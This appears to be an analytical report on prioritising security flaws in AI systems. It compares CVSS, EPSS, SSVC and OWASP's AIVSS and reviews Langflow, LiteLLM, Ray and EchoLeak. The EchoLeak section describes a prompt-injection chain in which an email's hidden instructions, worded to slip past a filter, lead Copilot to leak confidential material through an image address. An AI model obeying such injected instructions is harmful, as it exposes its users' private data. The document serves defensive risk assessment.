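Flaws in AI libraries normally do get CVEs, but the records may now contain less information. NIST, which runs the NVD, used to aim to add details to every CVE, which it calls enrichment. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would do this only for CVEs that meet certain criteria. It had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* gives the three criteria:

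- The CVE is in the KEV catalogue, in which case NIST aims to enrich it within one business day.
- The federal government uses the affected software.
- The software is critical as defined by a US executive order, for example because it runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data.

Other CVEs still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority, and anyone can email NIST to request enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one. A model gateway might well qualify as critical software, but a small library that splits manuals into passages for the document store might not qualify unless a federal agency uses it.

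Enrichment includes a standard list of the affected products and versions, which scanning tools match against the software a company runs. Without that list, the mail-order company's scanner may never report a flaw in its document store. EPSS scores could also become less accurate. Version 3 took 1,299 of its 1,477 variables (the vendor labels, weakness types and CVSS metrics) from the NVD alone. The size of the effect is unknown, because the number of variables doesn't show how much they influence the score, and version 5 may get the same facts elsewhere. A team that depends on a little-known AI library should follow the project's own security notices rather than wait for the NVD.

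### Substitutes for exploitation data

For a weakness with no score, a team has to make its own estimate. It can start with how often attackers try and how often they succeed. If there are *n* attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is:

- p = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts a year give about a 40% chance of at least one success, the same probability used for malicious tickets in the earlier expected-loss example. Fifty attempts give a 92% chance.

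Honeypots and logs provide evidence about *n*. The company can put a decoy gateway on the internet, give it worthless keys and count the strangers who try to break in. It can also search real tickets for hidden instructions. If it checks 3,000 tickets and finds none, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases checked, and it holds only if the search would have recognised an attack. Decoys mainly attract attackers who scan the internet indiscriminately, so they provide little evidence about attackers who target this company specifically.

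Incident databases show what attackers have done to others. They are more useful for finding kinds of attack than for estimating how common each kind is, because many companies don't report a leaked email and nobody knows how many similar assistants had no incident. VulnCheck's count of 28 exploited flaws in AI products also doesn't show how many installations were not exploited.

Red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, provide an estimate of *s* but don't show whether anyone will attack. In *FORGE*, Shaikh (2026) had AI agents attack 603 known CVEs in small applications built for the purpose. The agents at least triggered the flaw in 67.8% of cases, at $1.50 per CVE, and the rate stayed close to 68% whether the EPSS score was high or low. Attackers evidently ignore many flaws they could exploit. They may ignore fewer as attacks become this cheap,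 though Shaikh's applications were designed to be exploitable and real targets are harder. A success rate also goes out of date when the company changes its model or prompts, and it will be too low if the testers used a fixed list of attacks while real attackers learn from each failure.

There may be no past attempts to steal model weights that the team can count. It can instead consider which known groups would want the model, what they have managed elsewhere and which steps they would have to complete. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a capable group tries in a given year, a 20% chance that it then gets into the cluster, and a 25% chance that it then copies the weights before anyone stops it. The chance of theft that year is the product of these, 0.5%. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the chance could be from 0.06% to 4%. If the theft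 would cost $50 million, the expected loss would be between about $31,000 and $2 million a year.

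## Where severity and exploitation rank vulnerabilities differently

CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood, so their rankings need not match. Several studies have measured how far the rankings differ, and some have checked them against what attackers later did. The studies cover ordinary CVEs, but four flaws in AI products show the same disagreements, over periods ranging from hours to years.

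### Coverage and efficiency

A small example shows how coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, trades off against efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose the mail-order company has 200 known flaws in its software, and attackers will use ten of them in the coming year:

| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
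|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 200 | 10 | 100% | 5% |
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 100 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| EPSS of 0.1 or more | 20 | 5 | 50% | 25% |

The severity rule works well if the company has time for 100 repairs. If it has time for only 20, a random choice from the 100 severe flaws would include 1.8 exploited ones on average, compared with five on the EPSS list. Any rule can reach high coverage by selecting enough flaws, so a coverage figure means little without the number of repairs required.

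Both fractions count every flaw equally, whatever loss it would cause. The EPSS rule's coverage would still be 50% if the five flaws it misses included the gateway bug that would cost $2 million. None of the studies below measures losses either, so they can't show which rule saves the most money.

### Four systems on 600 flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compares four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides CVSS and EPSS, it includes SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision tree. SSVC asks whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The result is an action instead of a score. In CISA's version the actions are Track, Track\*, Attend and Act, in rising order of urgency.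 The fourth system, the Exploitability Index, is a research model that reads a flaw's description and takes account of how often attackers have exploited the same product. (Hellsten and colleagues mistake it for Microsoft's own rating of the same name.)

Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. That is more than chance would produce, since four random lists of 100 out of 600 would share about 0.5 flaws on average. But ties made some lists much longer than intended, which made overlap more likely. The CVSS top 20, for example, contained 198 flaws because the researchers kept every flaw that tied for a place.

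The study also reports almost no agreement between the scoring systems, as measured by Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No pair of systems scored above 0.03. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, which divides each scale into equal bands. An EPSS score of 0.25 is higher than those of about 95% of CVEs, but it falls in a lower band than a CVSS score of 8, so the method counts the two as disagreeing. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores, showed a weak to moderate link between CVSS and EPSS.

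Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalogue. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of at least 7.0, but so did more than half of the 600. A team using that threshold would have had to fix over 300 flaws, with coverage of 92% and efficiency below 4%. Selecting the flaws with the highest EPSS scores would have been more efficient but would have missed most of the exploited ones. The top three EPSS bands that contained any flaws held four in total, one of which was in the catalogue, giving coverage of 8% and efficiency of 25%. Of the other 12 exploited flaws, nine had EPSS scores below 0.1 and three had no score.

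SSVC's results look far better, partly because the assessors had used the KEV catalogue to answer the decision tree's question about exploitation. When they assumed that the affected systems were of medium importance, SSVC put eight flaws in its top category, and attackers had exploited all eight. The tree should take known exploitation into account in practice, but these results aren't evidence that it can predict exploitation.

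The study covers one vendor and thirteen exploited flaws, too few to show which system best predicts attacks. Its EPSS scores all come from 9 July 2024, when Microsoft had just released the last batch and 142 of the 600 flaws had no score.

### Tied scores and a fixed budget

In a larger test from November 2026, Martinuz and Ceravolo imagined a team that can examine only 5% of new CVEs. They reconstructed each CVE's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, made one list by CVSS and another by EPSS, and counted how many CVEs on each list CISA added to the KEV catalogue in the next 180 days.

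| | CVEs from mid-March to December 2025 | CVEs from January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible CVEs | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |
| CVSS places decided by a tie-break | 1,678 | 589 |

The last row matters most to a team that sorts its list by severity. In the 2025 group, 241 CVEs scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 that scored exactly 9.8. Because these were tied, Martinuz and Ceravolo took the earliest published. Other choices among the tied CVEs would have included three to nine of the later KEV entries. EPSS included 16, so its lead in 2025 doesn't depend on the tie-break.

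CVSS's narrow defeat in 2026 depended on how ties were broken. It could have caught anywhere from one to five flaws, and a random draw among the tied flaws would have caught 2.6 on average. Taking the earliest CVEs first filled every place by 11 February, which excluded a flaw scored 9.8 that appeared on 11 March and that CISA later listed. Real teams also have a tie-break, even if it is only the order in which a scanner prints its results, and it may determine most of their choices.

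The result also depends on who assigned the CVSS scores. Sources other than NVD, such as the organisation that issued the CVE, supplied about 76% of the scores in the 2025 group and 65% in the 2026 group. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded those scores, the CVSS list included one later KEV entry for 2025 and none for 2026. They give the example of CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in the workflow tool n8n, which was on the CVSS list after a week with a score of 9.9 from another provider. By day 30 NVD had scored it 8.8. Their method gave priority to the NVD score, so the flaw dropped off the list. Its EPSS score had meanwhile risen enough to keep it on the EPSS list, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue in March 2026.

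A team could use both lists, but it would have more CVEs to examine. In 2025 the lists had only 268 CVEs in common, so a team that worked through both would have examined 3,570 and caught 19 of the 40 later entries. If it had doubled the length of the EPSS list instead, it would have examined 3,837 and caught 20. In 2026 the combined lists caught five of 11, compared with three for a doubled EPSS list, though with numbers this small a single flaw makes a large difference.

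Martinuz and Ceravolo's test leaves out the fastest attacks because it excludes the 92 CVEs from the 2025 group that CISA had added to its KEV catalogue by day 30. That is more than twice as many as CISA added later. Of the 60 CVEs that CISA had yet to add on day 7, EPSS caught 23 and CVSS caught 14. Both groups also predate version 5 of EPSS, and the KEV catalogue is an incomplete record of exploitation.

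### Disagreement without an outcome

In September 2026, Hellsten and colleagues published a comparison of CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, using 659 vulnerability records from their reconstructed power network. IronMiner is a product of the defence company Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the study's six authors.

EPSS and IronMiner ranked flaws similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with all the others, partly because it put 621 of the 659 records in its lowest category, which left few differences to rank. For the 113 records with both CVSS version 2 and version 3 scores, the two scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by 5.7 at most.

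The study has no data on which of these flaws attackers later used, so it can't show which ranking was more accurate where they disagree. The agreement between EPSS and IronMiner isn't independent confirmation, because both learned from evidence of exploitation. IronMiner's developers trained it to recognise entries in the KEV catalogue, so identifying 87.3% of them is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

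Hellsten and colleagues also suggest ways to combine the scores. One formula multiplies CVSS by an SSVC number from 2 to 10, divides by 10, then multiplies by one plus the EPSS probability. They call it a heuristic and leave testing for later, and its arithmetic gives likelihood very little influence. Take two flaws in the lowest SSVC category:

- CVSS 9.8, EPSS 0.01: 9.8 × 0.2 × 1.01 = 1.98
- CVSS 6.0, EPSS 0.60: 6.0 × 0.2 × 1.60 = 1.92

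The second flaw is sixty times as likely to be attacked but still ranks lower, because the last factor can at most double a score. In an expected-loss calculation, a sixtyfold difference in probability changes the result by a factor of sixty.

### Filtering by threat, then by severity

Shimizu and Hashimoto use the scores in sequence instead of combining them. They first select flaws that are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088. Selected flaws with a CVSS score of at least 7.0 need urgent repair, within days for KEV entries and within two to four weeks for the rest. The security team monitors the selected flaws that score below 7.0 and leaves all other flaws to routine patching.

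They tested the rule on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Public reports from security vendors identified 90 of these as exploited. The number of flaws selected in the last three rows below follows approximately from the published percentages:

| Rule | Flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 16,182 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 900 | 48.9% | 4.9% |
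| Two-stage filter | 850 | 85.6% | 9.1% |
| KEV catalogue alone | 105 | 86.7% | 74.3% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that their filter is 18 times as efficient as CVSS and cuts urgent work by about 95%. But the KEV catalogue caught 78 of the 90 exploited flaws, one more than the filter, and required about an eighth of the work.

That result overstates the catalogue's performance. The researchers used the catalogue as it stood on the last day of the study period, so it included flaws that attackers had already exploited, and selecting those required no prediction. CISA and the vendors also learn about many of the same attacks from one another. Measured against the broader sensor data that Jacobs and colleagues used, the catalogue's coverage was 5.9%. The definition of exploitation can therefore matter more than the choice of rule.

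The severity stage also excluded eight exploited flaws that the KEV catalogue and EPSS together would have caught, reducing the total from 85 to 77. Shimizu and Hashimoto defend postponing most of the eight, which needed local access or a user's help, but concede that two may have deserved urgent repair because attackers could reach them over a network. They also claim that combining the two sources found 48 exploited flaws that neither would find alone. Their table doesn't support this, because 41 of the 48 were in the KEV catalogue and the other seven had high EPSS scores.

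The evidence favours EPSS over CVSS when a team can fix only a small share of the flaws on its list, and it favours known exploitation over both. However, even the better lists miss many flaws. The evidence also covers large groups of flaws, while a team that runs an AI system often has to decide about a single flaw on a particular day.

### Langflow: attackers within 20 hours

CVE-2026-33017 affected Langflow, the workflow tool whose earlier flaw was the worked example for CVSS. Langflow lets users publish a workflow that others can run without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), anyone could send a different workflow in its place, containing Python code, and the server would run that code without restrictions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives it the same scores as the earlier flaw, 9.8 in CVSS v3.1 and 9.3 in v4.0.

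The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026). Two days later, the cloud security company Sysdig reported in *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) that it had seen the first attack within 20 hours of the advisory. Nobody had released attack code by then. Attackers worked out the method from the advisory's detailed description and scanned the internet for targets, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). They took keys and credentials that gave access to connected databases.

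| Date in 2026 | What a team could know | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | The severity, and that no login is needed | Take Langflow off the public internet that day, whether or not a patch is ready |
| 18 March | Attackers are trying the flaw | Assume that any server still exposed may have lost its keys; save the logs and replace the keys |
| 20 March | NVD receives the CVE record | Use scanners to look for forgotten installations |
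| Up to 8 April | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and federal agencies must deal with it by this date | Finish patching, and investigate every server that was exposed after 17 March |

A team that waited for evidence of exploitation would have acted too late. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first successful data theft just before the 25-hour mark. EPSS almost certainly had no score until the CVE record appeared, more than a day after the first attack. The federal deadline came three weeks after that attack. Sysdig observed the attacks with honeypots, so its findings show how quickly attackers began looking for targets but not how many companies they stole data from.

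Good evidence about the likelihood of exploitation was available on the first day, though not as a forecast. Exploiting the flaw required no login or help from a user, the advisory explained how it worked, and attackers had already exploited a very similar flaw in the same product. Aviral Srivastava found the new flaw, the same mistake at another web address, while checking how Langflow's developers had repaired the old one.

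The severity score stayed at 9.3 after news of the attacks. By June the v4.0 vector included the threat metric's Attacked value, but v4.0 scoring already assumed that value by default.

### LiteLLM: a condition that stopped holding

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway like the one the mail-order company uses. Help Net Security reports that the cloud security firm Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. One of LiteLLM's flaws, CVE-2026-42271, seemed to be exploitable only with a valid key. Based on that information, it was reasonable to rank the flaw below those that could be exploited without a key, limit who held keys, and patch on the normal schedule.

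CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM, let an attacker exploit the LiteLLM flaw without a key wherever both flaws were present. The LiteLLM flaw itself had not changed, but a gateway that strangers could reach now needed the same treatment as Langflow. The company would have to close it to the internet at once, update both components, and search the logs for requests that should have needed a key. If it found signs of an intruder, it would also have to replace every provider key stored on the gateway.

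Scores miss such chains because analysts rate each flaw on its own. An invented pair, rated under v3.1, shows the effect:

| | Login needed | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the framework | No | Strangers can read a little information | 5.3 |
| Flaw in the gateway | Yes | Full control | 8.8 |
| Both together | No | Full control | 9.8 |

A team that treats only scores of 9.0 and above as urgent would postpone both flaws. The right way to score them together is to combine the easier entry of one with the greater damage of the other, which gives 9.8, more than averaging the scores or taking the higher one would. FIRST's CVSS guidance allows analysts to score a chain by combining flaws like this, but someone has to notice the chain first. The framework's developers don't know what every product built on it keeps behind the login, and the gateway's developers rated their flaw on the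 assumption that the login worked.

EPSS forecasts have the same gap, because they also give each CVE its own probability. Suppose the chance that an attacker steals a key and uses the gateway flaw is 2% a year, and the chance that a stranger tries to chain the two flaws is 30%. The second flaw then makes the gateway flaw fifteen times as likely to be exploited. Multiplying the two flaws' separate probabilities would give an even worse estimate, because it treats the attacks as unrelated when the same attacker uses both.

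A team can catch some chains by recording why it postponed each flaw. If it postponed one because an attacker would need a valid key, it should reopen the case whenever somebody reports a flaw in whatever checks the keys. To do that, it needs a list of its software that includes components inside other components, since few people who install LiteLLM will think to check for flaws in Starlette, which LiteLLM uses. Repairing either flaw breaks the chain, so the team can choose which to repair. If an update to LiteLLM has to wait for testing, updating Starlette may be enough to restore the login check.

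Attackers also appear to have reached LiteLLM through other organisations' software. On 19 March 2026 they published a malicious release of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and altered related tools to steal credentials. Help Net Security reports that this probably led to the compromised LiteLLM packages that then appeared on PyPI, the public store of Python software. LiteLLM's developers paused new releases and called in outside investigators. A company could be harmed by installing an update promptly, and no rating of LiteLLM's own code would have revealed the danger. The Trivy compromise received an identifier, CVE-2026-33634, but only so that teams could track the consequences. The remedy was to check which versions had run and replace any credentials they could have read.

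### EchoLeak: severe, with no known victim

Microsoft gave a severity score of 9.3 to CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs discovered and named EchoLeak. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company's email and documents. To exploit the flaw, an attacker sends the employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material. The instructions make Copilot put some of that material into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sends the material to the attacker when it loads the image.

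Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed its service in May and disclosed the flaw in June, saying that no customers had been affected. This statement is better evidence than a low EPSS score would be, because Microsoft could examine its own service and outside sensors could not. But it is still the vendor's own statement, and an email that nobody had to click leaves few traces for customers to check.

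Customers didn't know about EchoLeak before June, and by then Microsoft had already fixed it, so they had nothing to patch. A team that sorted its list by severity would still have put it near the top. The team would have been better off asking which documents Copilot could read, whether it needed to retrieve email from strangers, and whether other assistants in the company loaded images from addresses that a model had written.

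EchoLeak was also a chain. Aim Labs got the email past a filter for malicious instructions by wording it as though it were addressed to a person. The image address then had to get past Copilot's restrictions on outside links. All these steps took place in Microsoft's own service, so Microsoft could rate them together, and the score reflected the whole attack. With LiteLLM and Starlette, the steps were in two separate projects, and nobody was responsible for rating the combined attack.

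### Ray: the disputed flaw

Developers use Ray, an open-source program, to spread AI work over many machines. Anyone who could reach its job-submission interface could run programs on those machines without logging in. The flaw became public as CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputed that it was a flaw. Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run users' programs, and it instructed customers in its documentation to keep Ray inside a network they trusted.

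The argument is sound for customers who followed the documentation, but many didn't. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers since September 2023, two months before the CVE. They installed cryptocurrency miners and stole passwords and access tokens for other services. The dispute made the problem harder to notice, because some scanning tools leave out disputed CVEs. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a Ray installation is open to the internet, but did not change its position on the design.

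In November 2025 Oligo described a new campaign in which attackers used Ray's own features to spread from one cluster to the next. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign, though an exposed server isn't necessarily a compromised one. Ray version 2.52, released around the same time, added a token-based login but left it off by default, so upgrading alone did not protect a cluster.

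The correct response hardly changed over those two years. In November 2023, regardless of who was right about the label, a team had to check whether strangers could reach its Ray servers and block them if so. After March 2024, it also had to treat any server that had been exposed as compromised, replace the credentials stored there, and rebuild the machine. Since late 2025, it has been able to turn on the token login as a second barrier.

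### Comparing the four cases

Ranking by severity would have correctly put Langflow and Ray near the top at once. It would also have put EchoLeak there, although customers could do nothing about it, and it would have ranked the LiteLLM flaw too low until somebody considered it together with Starlette. Teams that waited for proof of exploitation would have acted hours too late on Langflow and months too late on Ray. Waiting would have done no harm with EchoLeak, but only because Microsoft fixed it.

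Despite their different scores, Langflow, LiteLLM and Ray are all ordinary server software that holds valuable credentials or computing power, and the danger in each depended on whether strangers could reach it. Owners could check this at any time, even before a score or forecast existed. Closing the servers to the internet would have protected all three.

It would not have worked against EchoLeak. Anyone who can send email to an inbox that an assistant reads can attack the assistant, even if its servers are behind a firewall, and the company usually can't stop the assistant from reading incoming email without giving up what it bought the assistant for.

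## Scoring weaknesses of models and agents

Microsoft could give EchoLeak a severity score because it was one complete attack on one product. The underlying weakness is harder to score. For example, the mail-order company's assistant sometimes obeys instructions it finds in tickets, and an analyst who tries to score this tendency has to answer questions written for software bugs.

### Where the usual questions fit badly

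An attack on a model may work only once in a hundred attempts, even with identical wording. CVSS can't record that success rate, because its closest metric, Attack Complexity, has only two values, Low and High. A low success rate also offers little protection when attempts take little effort. A customer who files 100 malicious tickets, each with an independent 1% chance of working, will more likely than not get at least one through. The company's best protection may be to notice the first few dozen failures.

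The damage depends on what the company has connected to the model. The company might use the same model in two assistants, one that drafts replies for staff to check and one that sends them itself. A malicious ticket works equally often on both, but an employee deletes the strange draft from the first assistant, while the second sends a customer's file to a stranger. The model's developer doesn't know which arrangement a company has chosen, and no single Base score for the model would suit both.

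CVSS also counts only losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and some harms fall outside all three. A jailbroken assistant that insults customers in the company's name reveals no secrets, alters no records and stays online. On a strict reading all three impacts are None, which gives a score of 0. But an analyst could call the insult a loss of integrity, because the company's output is no longer what it intended. If anyone can make the attack over the internet, it then scores 5.3 under version 3.1 when the loss is judged minor and 7.5 when it is judged serious.

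### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well existing systems tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, mostly from research papers, with eight in each of seven groups:

- white-box jailbreaks, which use knowledge of the model's internals
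- black-box jailbreaks, which don't
- prompt injection
- evasion, in which altered inputs mislead the model or slip past its filters
- extraction of a model or its data
- inference, which reveals whether particular data was in the training set
- poisoning and backdoors

Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored every attack with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD averages ratings out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The Risk Rating from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, multiplies likelihood by impact, and they applied a form of it with 15 factors. They also used the version of SSVC, a decision tree, for software suppliers.

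GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI did the scoring, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged their scores. They also read each model's reasons and questioned the model when they thought it had misunderstood a factor.

The study measured variation in DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, the eight white-box jailbreaks scored 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6 and 9 for reproducibility. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation 1.32, so the coefficient is 17.6%. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories instead of numbers, the study used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer and rises as the answers spread out.

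Most factors varied little. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient below 10% in five of the seven groups. Of the 56 attacks, 55 had a CVSS Attack Vector of Network, and 53 were rated "proof of concept" for exploitation under SSVC. Attack Complexity was the only CVSS metric with relatively high entropy. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing systems are inadequate for these attacks because their factors don't distinguish between them. They call for new metrics and suggest including success rates.

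### What the uniform scores show

Uniform scores alone don't support that conclusion. If 55 of 56 attacks come over a network, Network is the correct rating for those 55. The study also measured variation within each group, where similar attacks should get similar ratings. CVSS did distinguish between the groups, rating extraction as a loss of confidentiality and poisoning as mainly a loss of integrity. The final scores varied more than the individual factors suggest, from 5.3 to 9.3 for poisoning and backdoors alone.

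There was no comparison group of ordinary flaws either, and thousands of those tie at 9.8.

The language models may have caused some of the uniformity in the scores. Llama gave three different black-box jailbreaks identical DREAD scores and gave their similar characteristics as the reason. GPT-4o gave two white-box jailbreaks the same OWASP ratings, then changed three of them when the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, so some of the variation came only from that request. Averaging the models' scores removed some of the remaining variation. For example, the three models rated the damage from one attack at 6, 5 and 8, and the study recorded a 6.

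Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine CVEs that already had official ratings. The models' CVSS answers fully matched the official ones for seven of them. But these CVEs date from 2014 to 2019, so the published answers were probably in the models' training data, which couldn't be the case for attacks that nobody had yet rated. With SSVC, the models matched all the official answers for only one of the nine CVEs. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings. This could explain why the models moved two flaws from "active" exploitation to "proof of concept", but it is unlikely to explain the three cases where they differed from the official ratings on how much control a flaw gives an attacker.

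Some of the published scores are also wrong. Three black-box jailbreaks have scores of 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4, but the CVSS formula gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7 for the answers printed beside them. These mistakes narrow the range of scores but don't affect the entropy figures, which are calculated from the answers.

A better test would have several security specialists independently rate the same attacks and a similar number of ordinary flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept that CVSS scores vary too little when analysts score attacks on models one at a time, but argue that CVSS becomes useful again when analysts score an attacker's whole route through a system. They did not repeat the original scoring. The case against using CVSS alone for models therefore rests more on its lack of a field for an attack's success rate than on the scores given to the 56 attacks.

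### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's scoring method, AIVSS, keeps CVSS and adds to it. Version 0.8 of *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks* describes the method, which is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an existing flaw more dangerous. An attacker who finds a database flaw in a reporting tool can read the database, but if the same flaw is in an agent, the agent might also interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

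The assessor begins with a CVSS v4.0 Base score and then rates the agent on ten factors. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the sum runs from 0 to 10. The last column is one plausible rating of the mail-order company's assistant:

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | It has none, or can only read | Its tools are broad and powerful | 0.5 |
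| Natural language | It takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 |
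| Identity | It always uses one account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Other agents | It works alone | It is part of a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its own tools or code | 0 |

The assistant's sum is 5.5. It gets a full point for persistence because it searches a store of old tickets, so one customer's text can affect another customer's conversation months later.

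The next input is a threat multiplier. It is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The default is 0.97. OWASP argues that, for agents, a demonstration is almost as bad as an attack because an injected instruction is ordinary language that anyone can copy, and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit.

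Last comes a mitigation factor, which is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection that someone has tested. The full calculation is:

- Uplift (AARS) = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Suppose the ticket flaw has a Base score of 6.0 and attackers are already using it. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.55 × 1.00 = 2.2, so without mitigation the flaw scores 8.2.

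### Why the result still follows severity

Consider two flaws in a more capable agent with a factor sum of 8 and no mitigation. Attackers are using the first, and nobody has ever reported an exploit for the second:

| | Attacked flaw | Flaw with no known exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS Base score | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Gap to 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap × 0.8 for the agent factors | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Uplift after the threat multiplier | 4.0 | 0.4 |
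| AIVSS | 9.0 | 9.4 |

The flaw that nobody has attacked still scores higher. AIVSS starts from the Base score, and all other factors together can add only part of the difference between that score and 10. A flaw with a Base score of 9.0 is only one point below the maximum, so evidence about attacks can hardly change its final score. If attackers began using this flaw, its score would rise only from 9.4 to 9.8.

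Attacks do affect the ranking, since the attacked flaw would outrank an unexploited one with a Base score of 8.0, which comes to 8.8. But the threat multiplier applies only to the uplift from the agent factors, so evidence of attacks affects the score less when the system behaves less like an agent, and has no effect when the factor sum is 0. Expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of an attack, but here evidence of attacks can at most double the uplift.

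OWASP would not have the team put the 9.4 first, because it treats scores within one severity band as equivalent for setting priorities, and 9.0 and 9.4 are both Critical. The rule therefore doesn't rank a flaw that attackers are using against one that they aren't. It also makes small differences at a boundary important. If the first flaw had been demonstrated but not used in attacks, it would score 8.9, which is High, and OWASP would treat the difference of 0.1 as meaningful.

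AIVSS rates nearly every flaw in a capable agent High or Critical. With a factor sum of 8, the default threat multiplier and no mitigation, every flaw with a Base score of 5.4 or more becomes Critical, and no flaw scores below High. The ten worked examples in OWASP's document show the same effect, with CVSS rating three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High.

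AIVSS changes the order of only one pair in OWASP's examples, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle the CVSS order. An attack that makes a chain of agents fail goes from 7.1 to 9.4, overtaking an impersonation attack that goes from 7.4 to 9.3, and both end up rated Critical. Larger changes are possible when a team compares very different agents. A flaw with a Base score of 5.0 and a public demonstration scores 8.9 in an agent with a factor sum of 8 but only 6.0 in one with a factor sum of 2. Distinguishing between such agents is the most useful thing AIVSS does, because CVSS Base scores don't do it.

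The choice of factors is open to question, however. All ten have the same weight, so remembering earlier sessions adds as much to the score as acting without approval. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant tools and the Base score is only 2.1, but its memory, opacity and other traits raise the result to 7.1, which is rated High. The Tools factor also double counts an agent's reach, because OWASP already tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate damage to other systems in CVSS.

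The mitigation factor affects the score more than any evidence of attacks. Strong protection caps every score at 6.7, so even the worst flaw becomes Medium, and partial protection caps scores at 8.3. The score therefore depends heavily on how an assessor classifies a measure. If the mail-order company makes an employee approve every email, the assessor could lower the assistant's autonomy to 0, which reduces the ticket flaw's score from 8.2 to 7.8, or count the approval as strong mitigation, which reduces it to 5.5. OWASP describes the multiplier for strong mitigation, 0.67, as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and that should later be corrected using organisations' experience.

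According to OWASP, when the uplift is much larger than the Base score, most of the danger comes from what the agent can do, so restricting its tools, memory or freedom to act will help more than repairing the flaw. This advice is useful even to a team that ignores the numbers.

### Scoring an attacker's route

Nagaraja and Bahsi score the routes an attacker could take through a system. Their case study is a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can look up health records. They start with three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records, or cutting off access to the system. For each goal, they draw an attack-defence tree, a diagram of the ways to reach the goal and the measures that block each step.

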